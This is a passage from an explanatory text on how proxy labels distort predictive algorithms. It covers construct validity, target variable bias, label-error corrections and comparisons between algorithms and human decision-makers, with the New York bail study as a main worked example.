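Social scientists call an unobserved target, such as medical need or job performance, a *construct*. A measure has *construct validity* if it captures the concept it stands for, and it is *reliable* if it gives consistent results. Guerdan and colleagues compare poor validity to statistical bias and poor reliability to variance. Cost is a very reliable measure, since anyone who adds up the same bills gets the same total, but in the health-cost study it was not a valid measure of need across racial groups. The clinic's nurses have nearly the opposite problem, because they try to judge need itself but disagree about it.

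Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into two steps. Developers first adopt a *measurement model*, an assumption about how the recorded data relate to the target, and then train a prediction model on those data. They can test the prediction model on records held back from training, but not the measurement model, because those records don't contain the target either. Many developers adopt a measurement model without noticing. For example, a team that trains on cost and calls the output "need" has assumed that the two are equivalent.

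Developers can test that assumption by training a model on one proxy and checking how well it predicts other outcomes that experts consider related to the target. The health-cost experiments did this, and they also show a weakness of the method. The cost model looked acceptable on overall figures because it found patients with many chronic conditions, and the problem showed up only in the breakdown by race.

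Guerdan and colleagues take a thought experiment called the Oracle Test from research on child-welfare screening. In it, people imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, then list the concerns that remain. In the clinic, a perfect forecast of cost would remove the 36 points of error that come from missing information. If the gap between cost and need were 9 points, an error of 81 (9 squared) would remain.

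Poor measurement is only one reason a label can differ from the target outcome. Guerdan and colleagues use the term *target variable bias* for five sources of systematic difference between the two.

| Source | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the target | Courts have data on re-arrests, not on all the crimes people commit |
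| Intervention effects | An earlier decision changed the outcome | A student passes because of tutoring, so she looks as if she never needed it |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial |
| Selection bias | Earlier decisions left some groups under-represented in the outcome data | Re-arrest models do worse for groups that judges often denied bail |
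| Confounding | Something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome | Doctors treat patients whose heart traces look bad, and the treatment then appears to cause deaths |

Measurement error can affect any label, including a volunteer's opinion on whether an online comment is toxic. The other four arise only when decisions affect outcomes, as they do in most courts, hospitals and welfare agencies. These four can mislead even when the record is accurate.

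Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted which patients would return to hospital. It rated people with asthma as lower risk. Their risk was lower in the data because hospitals were more likely to put them in intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had used the score to decide who needed intensive care, it could have denied asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

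A decision can push the proxy and the target in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues note that joining a treatment programme can raise a patient's costs while improving their health. If the home-nursing clinic retrained its model on next year's bills, the model might rate the patients the clinic had helped as needier than before.

### Is a bad label a reason to reject the method?

Wang and her co-authors Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think problems like these undermine a whole class of systems, which they call *predictive optimisation*. These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and an organisation then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. The approach appeals because it seems to replace a vague and disputed goal with a precise one, such as predicting re-arrest as accurately as possible. Developers can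 then advertise an accuracy figure.

The critics reply that the accuracy figure measures only how well the model predicts the proxy. Developers can rarely observe the outcome they care about, so some mismatch between it and the proxy will always remain, and to that extent the figure does not support the decision. If the mismatch also varies with race, as it probably does for arrests because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, the developer's claim of fairness fails too. Choosing a proxy also reopens the dispute about goals that prediction was supposed to settle. The police may want to issue more speeding tickets while the public wants safer roads, and a college that values several qualities in its students has to pick one to predict. Social scientists also use imperfect proxies, but mostly to study averages, whereas an error in an automated decision affects a particular person.

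Mismatch is one of seven objections in the paper, alongside the limited predictability of people's lives and the incentive to game a score. Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight systems they examined. They argue that developers can't redesign the systems to remove these problems without losing what made the approach attractive. They therefore call predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate" and want developers to prove that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

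Obermeyer and colleagues concluded from their results that "label biases are fixable". Changing one variable, the label, removed most of the measured bias, without a new statistical technique or an adjustment for race. On this view, a bad label is a design mistake that is easier to correct than the habits of a thousand doctors, because people can find it and change it in one place.

The critics are right that an accuracy figure cannot justify a system on its own. But although some mismatch always remains, it may be small. With a gap of 3 points, the clinic's algorithm had less than half the nurses' error. The objection also applies to the alternatives. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that an organisation without a predictive model would usually fall back on hand-written priority categories. For housing vouchers,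 those categories combine local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help, and they do not aim at any specific housing outcome. The mismatch is therefore a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but a weaker reason to presume that they will fail to meet it.

How much a label can be improved depends mostly on whether somebody can measure the target better, which is often possible in medicine. Philip and Ozkaya could study missed strokes because later evidence shows that a patient had one, even if the first doctor got it wrong. For heart attacks, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, treat the choice of label as a question about data. They consider troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and changes in the heart's electrical trace, and they ask what data one would collect with an unlimited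 budget. Test results depend less on a doctor's opinion than a diagnosis does, but they exist only for patients whom somebody decided to test. Wang and colleagues accept that, for medical images, the later course of a disease is a better label than an expert's reading.

Courts have no independent measure of offending comparable to a blood test in medicine. Arrests, charges and convictions all depend on where the police look and what prosecutors pursue. Surveys of victims can count crimes that the police missed, but they cannot link most of those crimes to a particular defendant. Job performance and child maltreatment are also hard to observe independently. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that criminal justice and employment present substantial measurement problems, and they call for investment in better labels. That is a reasonable research programme, but a court that has to choose a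 tool this year can't wait for those labels to be developed.

A flawed label may go unfixed even when it could be fixed. The manufacturer in the health-cost study was an industry leader, but it replicated the problem only after outside researchers had found it. The standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because they score algorithms on how well they predict cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it evaluated ten widely used ones.

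Predicting illness instead of cost may still not identify the patients who would benefit most from the programme. The health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student whom a model correctly identifies as likely to drop out, but who is leaving because she plans to move to another city. Extra support would do more for a student who is struggling with the work. To predict benefit, developers have to know what would happen to similar people with and without help, and ordinary records seldom contain that information.

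The four critics also co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which is more constructive. Liu and colleagues propose treating a predictive system as a change of policy and judging it by whether people end up better off. The results they cite from education are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, but an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts found weak effects or none. A trial like Georgia State's can show that a system helps even if its label is poor, because it measures graduation instead of predictive accuracy. However, such trials are slow, and somebody still has to decide which outcome to measure.

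## Which measurement errors average out, and which does the algorithm learn?

Every recorded outcome contains some error, but only part of that error reaches a model's predictions. Suppose typing mistakes at the clinic put each past patient's recorded cost 20 points too high or 20 points too low, with equal probability. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average recorded cost of past patients with similar files. The typing mistakes typically shift that average by about 20/√100 = 2 points if there are 100 such patients, and by about 0.2 points if there are 10,000.

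In general, when a label is the target plus an error,

average label = average target + average error,

where all three averages cover patients with the same file. If the average error is zero, the expected prediction is the same as it would be with perfect labels, and more data brings the actual prediction closer to it.

The errors must average zero among patients with the same file, not only across the clinic. The clinic's proxy gap averages zero overall, but the files reveal where patients live, and among distant patients the average error stays at −g however many files there are. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proves a version of this for linear regression. The fitted weights are right on average if the label's error is uncorrelated with the predictors and the target. When the label's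 error is correlated with a predictor, the prediction errors generally are too.

Accuracy tests can mislead here. Even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of 400 when tested against the mistyped costs, although the typing mistakes do almost no harm to the predictions. But the same test does not detect a proxy gap at all, as in the clinic's original figures.

The error may also depend on need itself. If bills rise by only 0.8 points for each point of need, perhaps because insurers cap what they pay, differences between the predictions shrink by a fifth. The clinic would still rank patients in the right order, but its scores would understate how much sicker some patients are than others.

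### Yes-or-no labels

Many labels, such as whether a patient has a diagnosis, have only two values. Egami and Shin (2026) note in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that errors in such a label cannot be independent of the truth. A sick patient's record can be wrong only by missing the illness, and a healthy patient's only by adding one.

Let p be the true probability of illness among patients with a given file. Let a be the share of true cases that the records miss, and b the share of healthy patients whom the records wrongly list as ill. The recorded probability is then

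p' = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people both have a true risk of 0.4, and b is 0.05 in both. The first group's records miss a fifth of cases, so they contain 320 of the 400 true cases and 30 false ones, and p' is 0.35. The second group's records miss two-fifths of cases, so they contain 240 true cases and 30 false ones, and p' is 0.27. A model that perfectly predicted recorded illness would give the groups scores of 0.35 and 0.27, and a cut-off of 0.3 would exclude everyone in the second group.

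Errors at the same rate for everyone do less damage. If a and b are both 0.2, a true risk of 0.1 becomes 0.26 and a true risk of 0.9 becomes 0.74. A risk of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so decisions that depend on whether a patient's risk is above or below 0.5 do not change. The scores move towards the middle but keep their order, as long as a and b add up to less than 1.

In practice, error rates often differ between groups. Mikhaeil and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 per cent of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance. If both groups had a true risk of 0.2 and nobody had a false diagnosis, the recorded risk would be 0.142 for the uninsured and 0.168 for the insured.

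The rates can also depend on the decision that the model informs. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses the health-cost data to estimate how often cost misclassified patients' medical need. Among patients outside the extra-care programme, b was 0.37 and a was 0.39. Among those enrolled, b was 0.64 and a was 0.13. With these rates, the formula converts a true risk of 0.4 to 0.47 for patients outside the programme and 0.73 for those in it. The researchers suggest that closer supervision raised enrolled patients' costs beyond what their illness would explain. However, the hospital had selected patients partly for high predicted costs, so some of the difference may have existed before they joined.

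### Errors in the predictors

Random errors in a model's inputs behave differently from random errors in its labels. Suppose need rises by exactly 1 point for each point of a patient's true frailty, but the files contain only a rough frailty reading, equal to true frailty plus a random error. The slope that a regression finds is the covariance of reading and need divided by the variance of the reading. The random error adds nothing to the covariance but does increase the variance, so

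estimated slope = true slope × variance of true frailty / (variance of true frailty + variance of the error).

The fraction on the right is the reading's *reliability*. If true frailty has a variance of 60 and the error has a variance of 40, the reliability is 0.6 and the slope shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. Adding more files makes the estimate of 0.6 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 1.

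Attenuation misleads a researcher who wants to know how frailty affects need, but the smaller slope is usually right for prediction. When a rough reading is 10 points above average, part of the excess is probably measurement error, so the best guess is that the patient's need is 6 points above average.

Problems arise when the quality of the readings varies. Suppose readings have a reliability of 0.9 at one hospital and 0.6 at another, and the hospitals have equal numbers of patients and the same spread of true frailty. A model that doesn't include the hospital as an input will use a slope of 0.72 for both. For a reading 20 points above average, it will predict 14.4 points of extra need, when the right figures are 18 at the first hospital and 12 at the second. Giving the model data on which hospital took each reading would solve this problem, but more data of the same kind would not. With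 several inputs, the effects are harder to predict, because other predictors correlated with frailty pick up part of the weight that the noisy reading loses.

### When an extra predictor makes things worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that a model trained on a proxy label won't necessarily give a useless predictor little weight. Designers often assume it will, so they give the model every available piece of data.

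They compare a simple model, which predicts the proxy from some set of predictors, with a larger model that also uses a new one. Let D be the change in a person's prediction when the designer adds the new predictor. Among people who are alike on the old predictors, D averages zero, since the simple model already predicts their average. Expanding the squares gives

change in error against the target = average of D² − 2 × average of (D × target).

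If the label is the target, the average of D × target equals the average of D², so the change in error is minus the average of D² and the extra predictor can only help. If the label is a proxy, D may be only weakly related to the target. When the covariance between D and the target is zero or negative among otherwise similar people, the larger model is worse, however much better it predicts the proxy.

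Suppose the clinic's model uses only current health, and that at each level of health half the patients live far away and have the same average need as the others. At each level, the model makes the same prediction for both groups, so the gaps in their costs cancel. Its error is 36 against need and, when g is 9, 36 + 81 = 117 against cost. Adding each patient's address lowers the error against cost to 36 and raises the error against need to 117. The clinic's algorithm therefore learns the proxy gap only because its files contain information about where patients live. Deleting the address might not be enough, since the number of past hospital visits provides much the same information.

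Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also give a simpler test for a new predictor that enters the model linearly. A designer should leave it out if its correlations with the proxy and with the target, holding the other predictors fixed, have opposite signs. Their equation implies that a predictor can do harm even when the signs agree. If its weight in a linear model of the proxy is positive, adding it increases the error whenever its weight in the same model of the target would be less than half that value.

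Their main illustration has a court predicting arrests as a proxy for reoffending. In the model, behaviour in one period has a correlation with behaviour in the next, and

arrests = 0.4 × neighbourhood policing + 0.4 × behaviour + chance.

Every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The simple model predicts future arrests from past arrests, and the larger one also uses neighbourhood policing. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, and behaviour in the two periods has a correlation of 0.4, the mean squared errors are as follows.

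| Predictors | Error against future arrests | Error against future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (the average for everyone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

With neighbourhood included, the model is the best of the three at predicting arrests but the worst at predicting behaviour. A court would predict behaviour better by giving every defendant the same score than by using this model.

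If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. That person is still more likely to be arrested again. In the larger model, each additional unit of policing raises the score by 0.37, even though among people with the same record it is associated with a fall of 0.08 in future offending.

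The result depends on how strongly neighbourhood and behaviour are related. With these settings, the two correlations have opposite signs only when the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour is below about 0.09. But leaving neighbourhood out is still better until the effect reaches about 0.38, because of the rule about half the weight.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also analysed 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They used real re-arrests as the proxy but simulated offending because nobody had observed it. Leaving out location improved predictions of offending if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. If they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, including location was better. The arrest data cannot show which is true. Other studies support the assumption that enforcement varies for the same behaviour.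 For example, phone-movement data show that the number of speeding tickets differs between neighbourhoods even after allowing for actual speeding.

Medical records allow a more direct test, because they measure health as well as cost. The researchers used a synthetic version of the health-cost data, which imitates the statistical patterns of the original without revealing any patient's details. Both models predicted future cost, the larger from 150 predictors, including race, sex, age and past spending, and the smaller from only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then counted the patients selected by each model who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients.

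This is an easy repair for an organisation that has only cost data, although someone still has to judge which predictors carry the distortion. The test also favoured the repair, because the records of current illness kept in the smaller model are closely related to the chronic diseases in the test.

Purely random label errors do not cause this problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the proxy equals the target plus an error independent of all the predictors, adding a predictor never increases the expected error in predicting the target. The new predictor changes predictions of the proxy exactly as it would change predictions of the target.

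### Past decisions as labels

Labels are often human judgements, like the ratings that developers use to train language models. In the earlier example, the formula fitted to the nurses' numerical ratings averaged out the differences between nurses but kept their shared 2-point bias.

With yes-or-no decisions, removing the noise can make a shared bias more damaging. Suppose that, at the same level of need, nurses used to admit 55 per cent of nearby patients and 45 per cent of distant ones. A model trained on their decisions would learn these rates accurately. If the clinic then admitted everyone whose predicted chance of admission was above one half, it would take all the nearby patients and none of the distant ones.

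Training on outcomes instead of decisions changes the result, sometimes in a surprising direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) analyses police searches for contraband, in which officers can see suspicious behaviour that the data do not record. Suppose that half the pedestrians in each racial group look nervous, and that 30 per cent of nervous people and 10 per cent of calm people carry contraband, so the true carrying rate is 20 per cent in both groups. Suppose also that biased officers search every Black pedestrian but only the nervous White ones. What a model learns from their records depends on whether it is trained to predict searches or the discovery of contraband.

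| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 100% |
| Whether officers search and find contraband, counting everyone else as innocent | 15% | 20% |
| Whether a search finds contraband, using searched people only | 30% | 20% |

The first two labels pass on the officers' bias. The third reverses it, because the White people in the data are only those who looked suspicious, while the Black people are a representative sample of their group. Rambachan and Roth prove that, in this setting, more bias against a group in the searches leads to more favourable predictions for that group. The result assumes that officers honestly record what they find and that they have information the model lacks. If the data included nervousness, the model could estimate the rate correctly for nervous people of both races.

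Noise in human decisions can help here, because it lets through cases that a consistent but biased decision-maker would always reject. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, makes this argument with a model of hiring. A recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two kinds of candidate to interview. The recruiter favours the weaker kind but sometimes picks the stronger kind for irrelevant reasons, such as mood. The data record a success only if a candidate is interviewed and passes, so candidates who never got an interview count as failures. An algorithm trained on these data always picks the kind with the higher recorded success rate.

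Suppose the stronger candidates would pass 60 per cent of interviews and the weaker ones 30 per cent.

| How often the recruiter picks the stronger kind | Recorded success, stronger | Recorded success, weaker | Recruiter's pass rate | Algorithm's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | 42% | 60% |

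The algorithm learns nothing new from a perfectly consistent recruiter, so it copies the bias. If the recruiter is slightly noisy, some of their choices are right by accident, and the algorithm does worse than the recruiter because it removes those accidents. Once the recruiter picks the stronger kind of candidate more than a third of the time, the data contain enough of these candidates' successes for the algorithm to prefer them. Even then, it underestimates their advantage. In the last row, their true pass rate is twice as high as the others', but their recorded success rate is only a third higher. This distortion disappears only if the recruiter chooses completely at random.

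Experts may therefore provide poor training data. If they are more consistent than novices but share a bias, their records contain fewer of the accidental choices an algorithm could learn from. Cowgill also shows that a model fits past decisions best when they contain little noise, so a designer who preferred the best-fitting model would tend to avoid the settings where automation could reduce bias most.

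Cowgill tested the theory at a large company that was hiring software engineers. In randomly selected cases, an algorithm trained to predict who would pass the company's interviews overrode the human screeners' choices. Candidates whom only the algorithm picked were 14 per cent more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than those the screeners also picked. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. As the theory predicts, the largest gains came from people whom screeners had seldom chosen but had judged inconsistently.

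This is good evidence that an algorithm can improve on the decisions it learned from, although it comes from one company and one kind of job. The theory also assumes that the screeners' unexplained choices are unrelated to candidates' quality. Once an algorithm makes all the decisions, it has no new accidental choices to learn from. Cowgill notes that experiments in which an organisation selects some cases at random produce the same kind of evidence far more efficiently.

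### Corrections and what they assume

Correcting a systematic error requires information that the proxy data don't contain. The simplest case is a yes-or-no label with known error rates, since rearranging the earlier formula gives

p = (p' − b) / (1 − a − b).

This correction gives the true risk of 0.4 for both groups, whose recorded risks are 0.35 and 0.27. But if an analyst assumed that the records missed a fifth of cases in the second group, as in the first, the second group's corrected risk would be only 0.29.

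When the error rates are unknown, two outside facts can be enough to find them, because the formula is a straight line with two unknowns. Guerdan and colleagues call such facts *anchors*. Among patients who certainly don't have the disease, the recorded rate is b, and among those who certainly do, perhaps because a biopsy confirmed it, the recorded rate is 1 − a. A reliable estimate of how common the disease is can replace either anchor. The method assumes that the error rates are the same for all patients who received the same treatment, so groups with different error rates need their own anchors.

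Guerdan and colleagues tested their correction on 60,000 simulated cases, in which treatment also affected the outcome. A model trained on the true outcomes was about 77 per cent accurate. The corrected model was 73 to 75 per cent accurate when it used the true error rates, but only 65 to 69 per cent accurate when it had to estimate them. When a and b were both 0.2, a model that allowed for treatment but did not correct for label error was 75 per cent accurate, consistent with the earlier point that equal error rates leave a risk of one half unchanged.

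**Several imperfect measures** can replace a perfect one if their errors are unrelated. Suppose three doctors each decide whether every patient has a disease. Their answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true rate of the disease and two error rates for each doctor. Two doctors would provide only three numbers for five unknowns. The analyst must also assume that at least one doctor is better than chance, because otherwise the equations cannot be used to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

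The calculation fails if the doctors tend to make the same mistakes, such as missing heart attacks without chest pain, because it treats their agreement as evidence that they were right. Egami and Shin developed their version for researchers who use several language models to label texts. It relaxes the assumption of independent errors by allowing the measures to share a source of error, such as the length or difficulty of a text, if the data record it. With a fourth measure, the analyst can also test whether the remaining errors look independent. The method corrects statistical results, such as the relationship between a text's tone and its readership, but does not produce a true label for each text.

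Analysts can also use several proxies to check one against another. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, treat a proxy that results from the target as unbiased if it does not depend on a person's group once the target is known. If people with the same score differ by group on such a proxy, they also differ by group on the target. Finding no difference on the proxy is less informative, because noise in the proxy can hide a difference in the target. The analyst also has to know beforehand which proxy is unbiased, and cannot work that out from the proxies alone.

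In a **Bayesian measurement model**, the analyst makes the assumptions explicit by treating the target as unknown, specifying how it leads to the recorded label, and supplying a range of plausible values for anything the data cannot determine. Mikhaeil and colleagues did this for diabetes, using a health survey that included blood tests. They assumed that people without insurance had to be sicker before they got a diagnosis, and used published rates of missed cases to estimate how much sicker. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, and adding insurance status as a predictor made this worse. The measurement model also used insurance status, but its predictions closely matched the blood-test results and were better than those of the ordinary models, with or without insurance status. With enough outside knowledge, modelling the distortion can work better than dropping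 the predictor responsible for it.

That knowledge is missing for crime. Mikhaeil and colleagues also applied their method to the arrest model, where it did almost as well as training on actual behaviour. But they had centred their assumptions on the correct values, including the one for the relationship between neighbourhood and offending. When they set that value incorrectly, the model's errors again varied with the level of policing. A court could try a range of values to see how much its scores changed, which would at least show how far the scores depended on an untested assumption.

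**A validated subsample** needs the fewest assumptions about the proxy. An organisation measures the target properly for a small random sample and uses

corrected average = proxy average for everyone + average of (target − proxy) in the sample.

Suppose the clinic's 5,000 distant patients have an average score of 51. The clinic thoroughly examines 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds that their need exceeds their score by 9 points on average, so the corrected average is 60. If the differences have a standard deviation of 6 points, the correction has a standard error of only 0.6. Adding 9 points to each distant patient's score would halve the gap between distant and nearby patients. To close it, the clinic would also have to examine a sample of nearby patients and learn that their scores are 9 points too high. Even then, a further gap would remain between, say, distant patients with and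 without cars.

The sample has to represent the people to whom the correction will apply. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to check this before it corrects anything. The software also tests whether the proxy is accurate for individuals, gives the right overall answer, and keeps the same relationship to the target in different settings. Darmon and colleagues prove that correcting a proxy that is already good enough makes the estimate worse, because the correction adds its own sampling error.

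A Meta team wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were running scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts, most of which had already attracted suspicion, and judged 31.9 per cent to be scams. After the team reweighted the sample to resemble all accounts, the estimate fell to 3.0 per cent. (Meta altered the published figures for confidentiality but preserved their relative sizes.) When the team corrected one proxy with the unweighted sample, it got 10.7 per cent, more than three times the reweighted estimate. The reweighted estimate was itself uncertain, because a small number of accounts carried much of the weight. After reweighting, none of the three proxies identified more than a third of the scam accounts, and the team rejected them all.

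Another team used a proxy for unpaid bills, an outcome that takes at least 60 days to observe. The proxy was too noisy to predict individual cases, but it got the direction of the effect right in 23 of 27 comparisons from past experiments. The team now uses it to decide whether a product change helps or harms, and waits for the actual outcome when it needs the size of the effect.

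## How can people and algorithms be scored fairly against each other?

To compare people with an algorithm, researchers need a recorded outcome to score both on, and often the only one available is the outcome that the algorithm learned to predict. In the clinic, this made the algorithm look more accurate than the nurses even when it was worse at judging need. The size of the distortion follows from the definition of mean squared error. Write the proxy as the target plus u, where u is the proxy's own error. For any set of predictions,

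error against proxy = error against target + average of u² − 2 × average of (prediction − target) × u.

The nurses try to judge need, so their mistakes are unrelated to u and the last term is zero. Scoring them on cost adds g² to their error. The algorithm has learned u, so its mistakes contain u and the last term is 2g². Scoring it on cost lowers its error by g². The comparison therefore shifts by 2g² in the algorithm's favour. When the gap is 3 points, this exaggerates the algorithm's real advantage from 59 to 77. When the gap is 9 points, it makes a disadvantage of 13 look like an advantage of 149.

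One solution is to study a decision whose recorded outcome is close to the target, but two problems remain. The first is *selective labels*, since a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial. The second is *omitted payoffs*, which are aims that the human decision-maker weighs but the algorithm's objective leaves out. If a judge releases a risky defendant who has a child to look after, a score based only on missed court dates may count a deliberate choice as a bad forecast. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tried to address both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City.

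### Outcomes that nobody observed

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem of selective labels while advising a company that made small loans. When the loan officers and the model disagreed about an application, repayment records showed who was right only if the officers had approved it. If they had refused an application that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

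These unknown cases limit how precisely anyone can score the model. Suppose that the officers refused 8 per cent of all applicants whom the model would approve, so that these disputed cases make up 8 per cent of the total, and that a bad loan and a wrongly refused one are equally serious errors. The model is wrong about all of these applicants if they would all have defaulted, and the officers are wrong about all of them if they would all have repaid. The difference between the two error rates could therefore be anywhere in a range 16 percentage points wide. More records of the same kind do not narrow this range, but a randomised trial of two groups of officers who work in different ways can, because each group approves some people whom the other would refuse.

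Analysts often fill in the missing outcomes by *imputation*, assuming that the people who were turned down would have behaved like approved people with the same records. This fails when the human has information that isn't in the records and uses it well. In a hypothetical example in the bail study's 2017 working paper, judges can see gang tattoos that aren't recorded in the data. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical records and 30 of them have a tattoo. If released, 10 per cent of those without a tattoo and 60 per cent of those with one would miss court. The judges release only the 70 without tattoos, and 7 of them miss court. An analyst using imputation would give all 100 a risk of 10 per cent and expect 10 to miss court if everyone were released, but the actual number would be 25.

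### The New York bail study

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, often by setting bail. Kleinberg and colleagues had records of 758,027 defendants who faced this decision in New York between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 73.6 per cent of them, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a required court date. State law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict it. They call the outcome "crime", but in the main New York results the word means missing a court date. The algorithm's inputs included the current charge, the criminal record, earlier missed court dates and age, but not race.

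Judges and the algorithm disagreed most about high-risk defendants. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have recognised it and still thought that it did not justify jail.

The researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones to separate the two explanations. In New York, the judge who hears a case is largely whoever is on duty, so judges in the same courthouse and month see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If both groups ranked defendants correctly, the second would jail the same people as the first, plus the riskiest of those whom the first released. Only a third of the extra people jailed came from the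 riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, although all of them could have, and the rest came from throughout the risk range.

This comparison largely avoids the problem of selective labels because the records show what people did after lenient judges released them. The table compares what would have happened if the court had also jailed some of those people, chosen in three different ways.

| Who picks the extra people to jail | Fall in failures to appear if jailing rises by 6.6 points | Rise in jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
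|---|---|---|
| The second most lenient fifth of judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| A model of judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| The algorithm that predicts failure to appear | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The algorithm gets the same result as the judges with less than half the extra jailing. It starts from the people released by the most lenient judges, so the comparison would be misleading if those judges were unusually good at spotting risks that are missing from the data. But a model trained only on the people they released also predicted accurately for defendants released by stricter judges, so the lenient judges do not seem to have had this skill.

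The middle row is a case of judgemental bootstrapping. Kleinberg and colleagues picked people in order of the predicted chance that a judge would jail them. The model had no data on missed court dates, the outcome used to score it, so training on that outcome could not have given it an advantage. Models of individual judges also beat those judges, so the improvement did not come only from pooling many opinions. The researchers conclude that whatever judges respond to beyond the recorded facts, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, adds noise to their decisions.

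That conclusion holds only if the judges' sole aim was to prevent missed court dates. A judge might depart from her usual practice because a defendant would lose his job if jailed. The model of her decisions leaves that reason out, and it scores better for doing so when only missed court dates count. The departures did make the judges worse at preventing missed court dates, but we can't conclude from the data that all of them were mistakes.

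The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264, and 113 of the others failed to appear. The algorithm would cut those failures to about 85, a reduction of 24.7 per cent, if it jailed the same number of people. Alternatively, it could jail about 153 people, 41.9 per cent fewer than the judges did, with no more failures to appear.

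In this simulation the algorithm releases some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers had to impute their behaviour. They also tried a very pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. This lowered the estimated reduction in failures to about 14 per cent (58 per cent of the main estimate) and the estimated reduction in jailing to about 19 per cent (44 per cent of the main estimate). Most of the fall in failures came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, whose behaviour did not need to be imputed. The gains therefore seem real, though their size is uncertain. The simulation also treats the algorithm's decisions as final, whereas judges can reject an algorithm's advice.

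### What else the judges may have wanted

New York's law made this an unusually good test, because the recorded outcome, failure to appear, was also what the law was meant to prevent. It is still a slightly imperfect proxy, because it counts forgetting a hearing the same as fleeing the country, although a judge would reasonably worry more about the second.

Judges may also care about things the law tells them to ignore, and the researchers checked the two most obvious, one of which was racial disparity. Members of racial and ethnic minorities made up 88.9 per cent of the people the judges jailed and 90.1 per cent of those the algorithm jailed. When the researchers barred the algorithm from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it lost almost none of its advantage. It also did better than the judges under a stricter rule that kept each minority's share of the jail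 population no higher than its share of all defendants.

The other was public safety. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court, while jailing the same share of people, also reduced rearrests by 11.1 per cent, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 per cent. The two risks overlap a great deal, and 62.7 per cent of the released defendants whom the algorithm rated most likely to miss court were arrested again before their cases ended.

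Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs or families, so they looked for indirect evidence in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Half of the 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the advice. This is weak evidence, since a judge might also follow official guidelines to avoid blame if a released defendant committed a serious crime.

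They chose bail because judges deciding bail have few aims that the comparison could leave out, and they warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing. A judge passing sentence may consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of reoffending. An algorithm that predicts reoffending better than the judge would not necessarily choose better sentences, because nobody has recorded how well a sentence serves the other aims.

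### How far the result carries to rearrest

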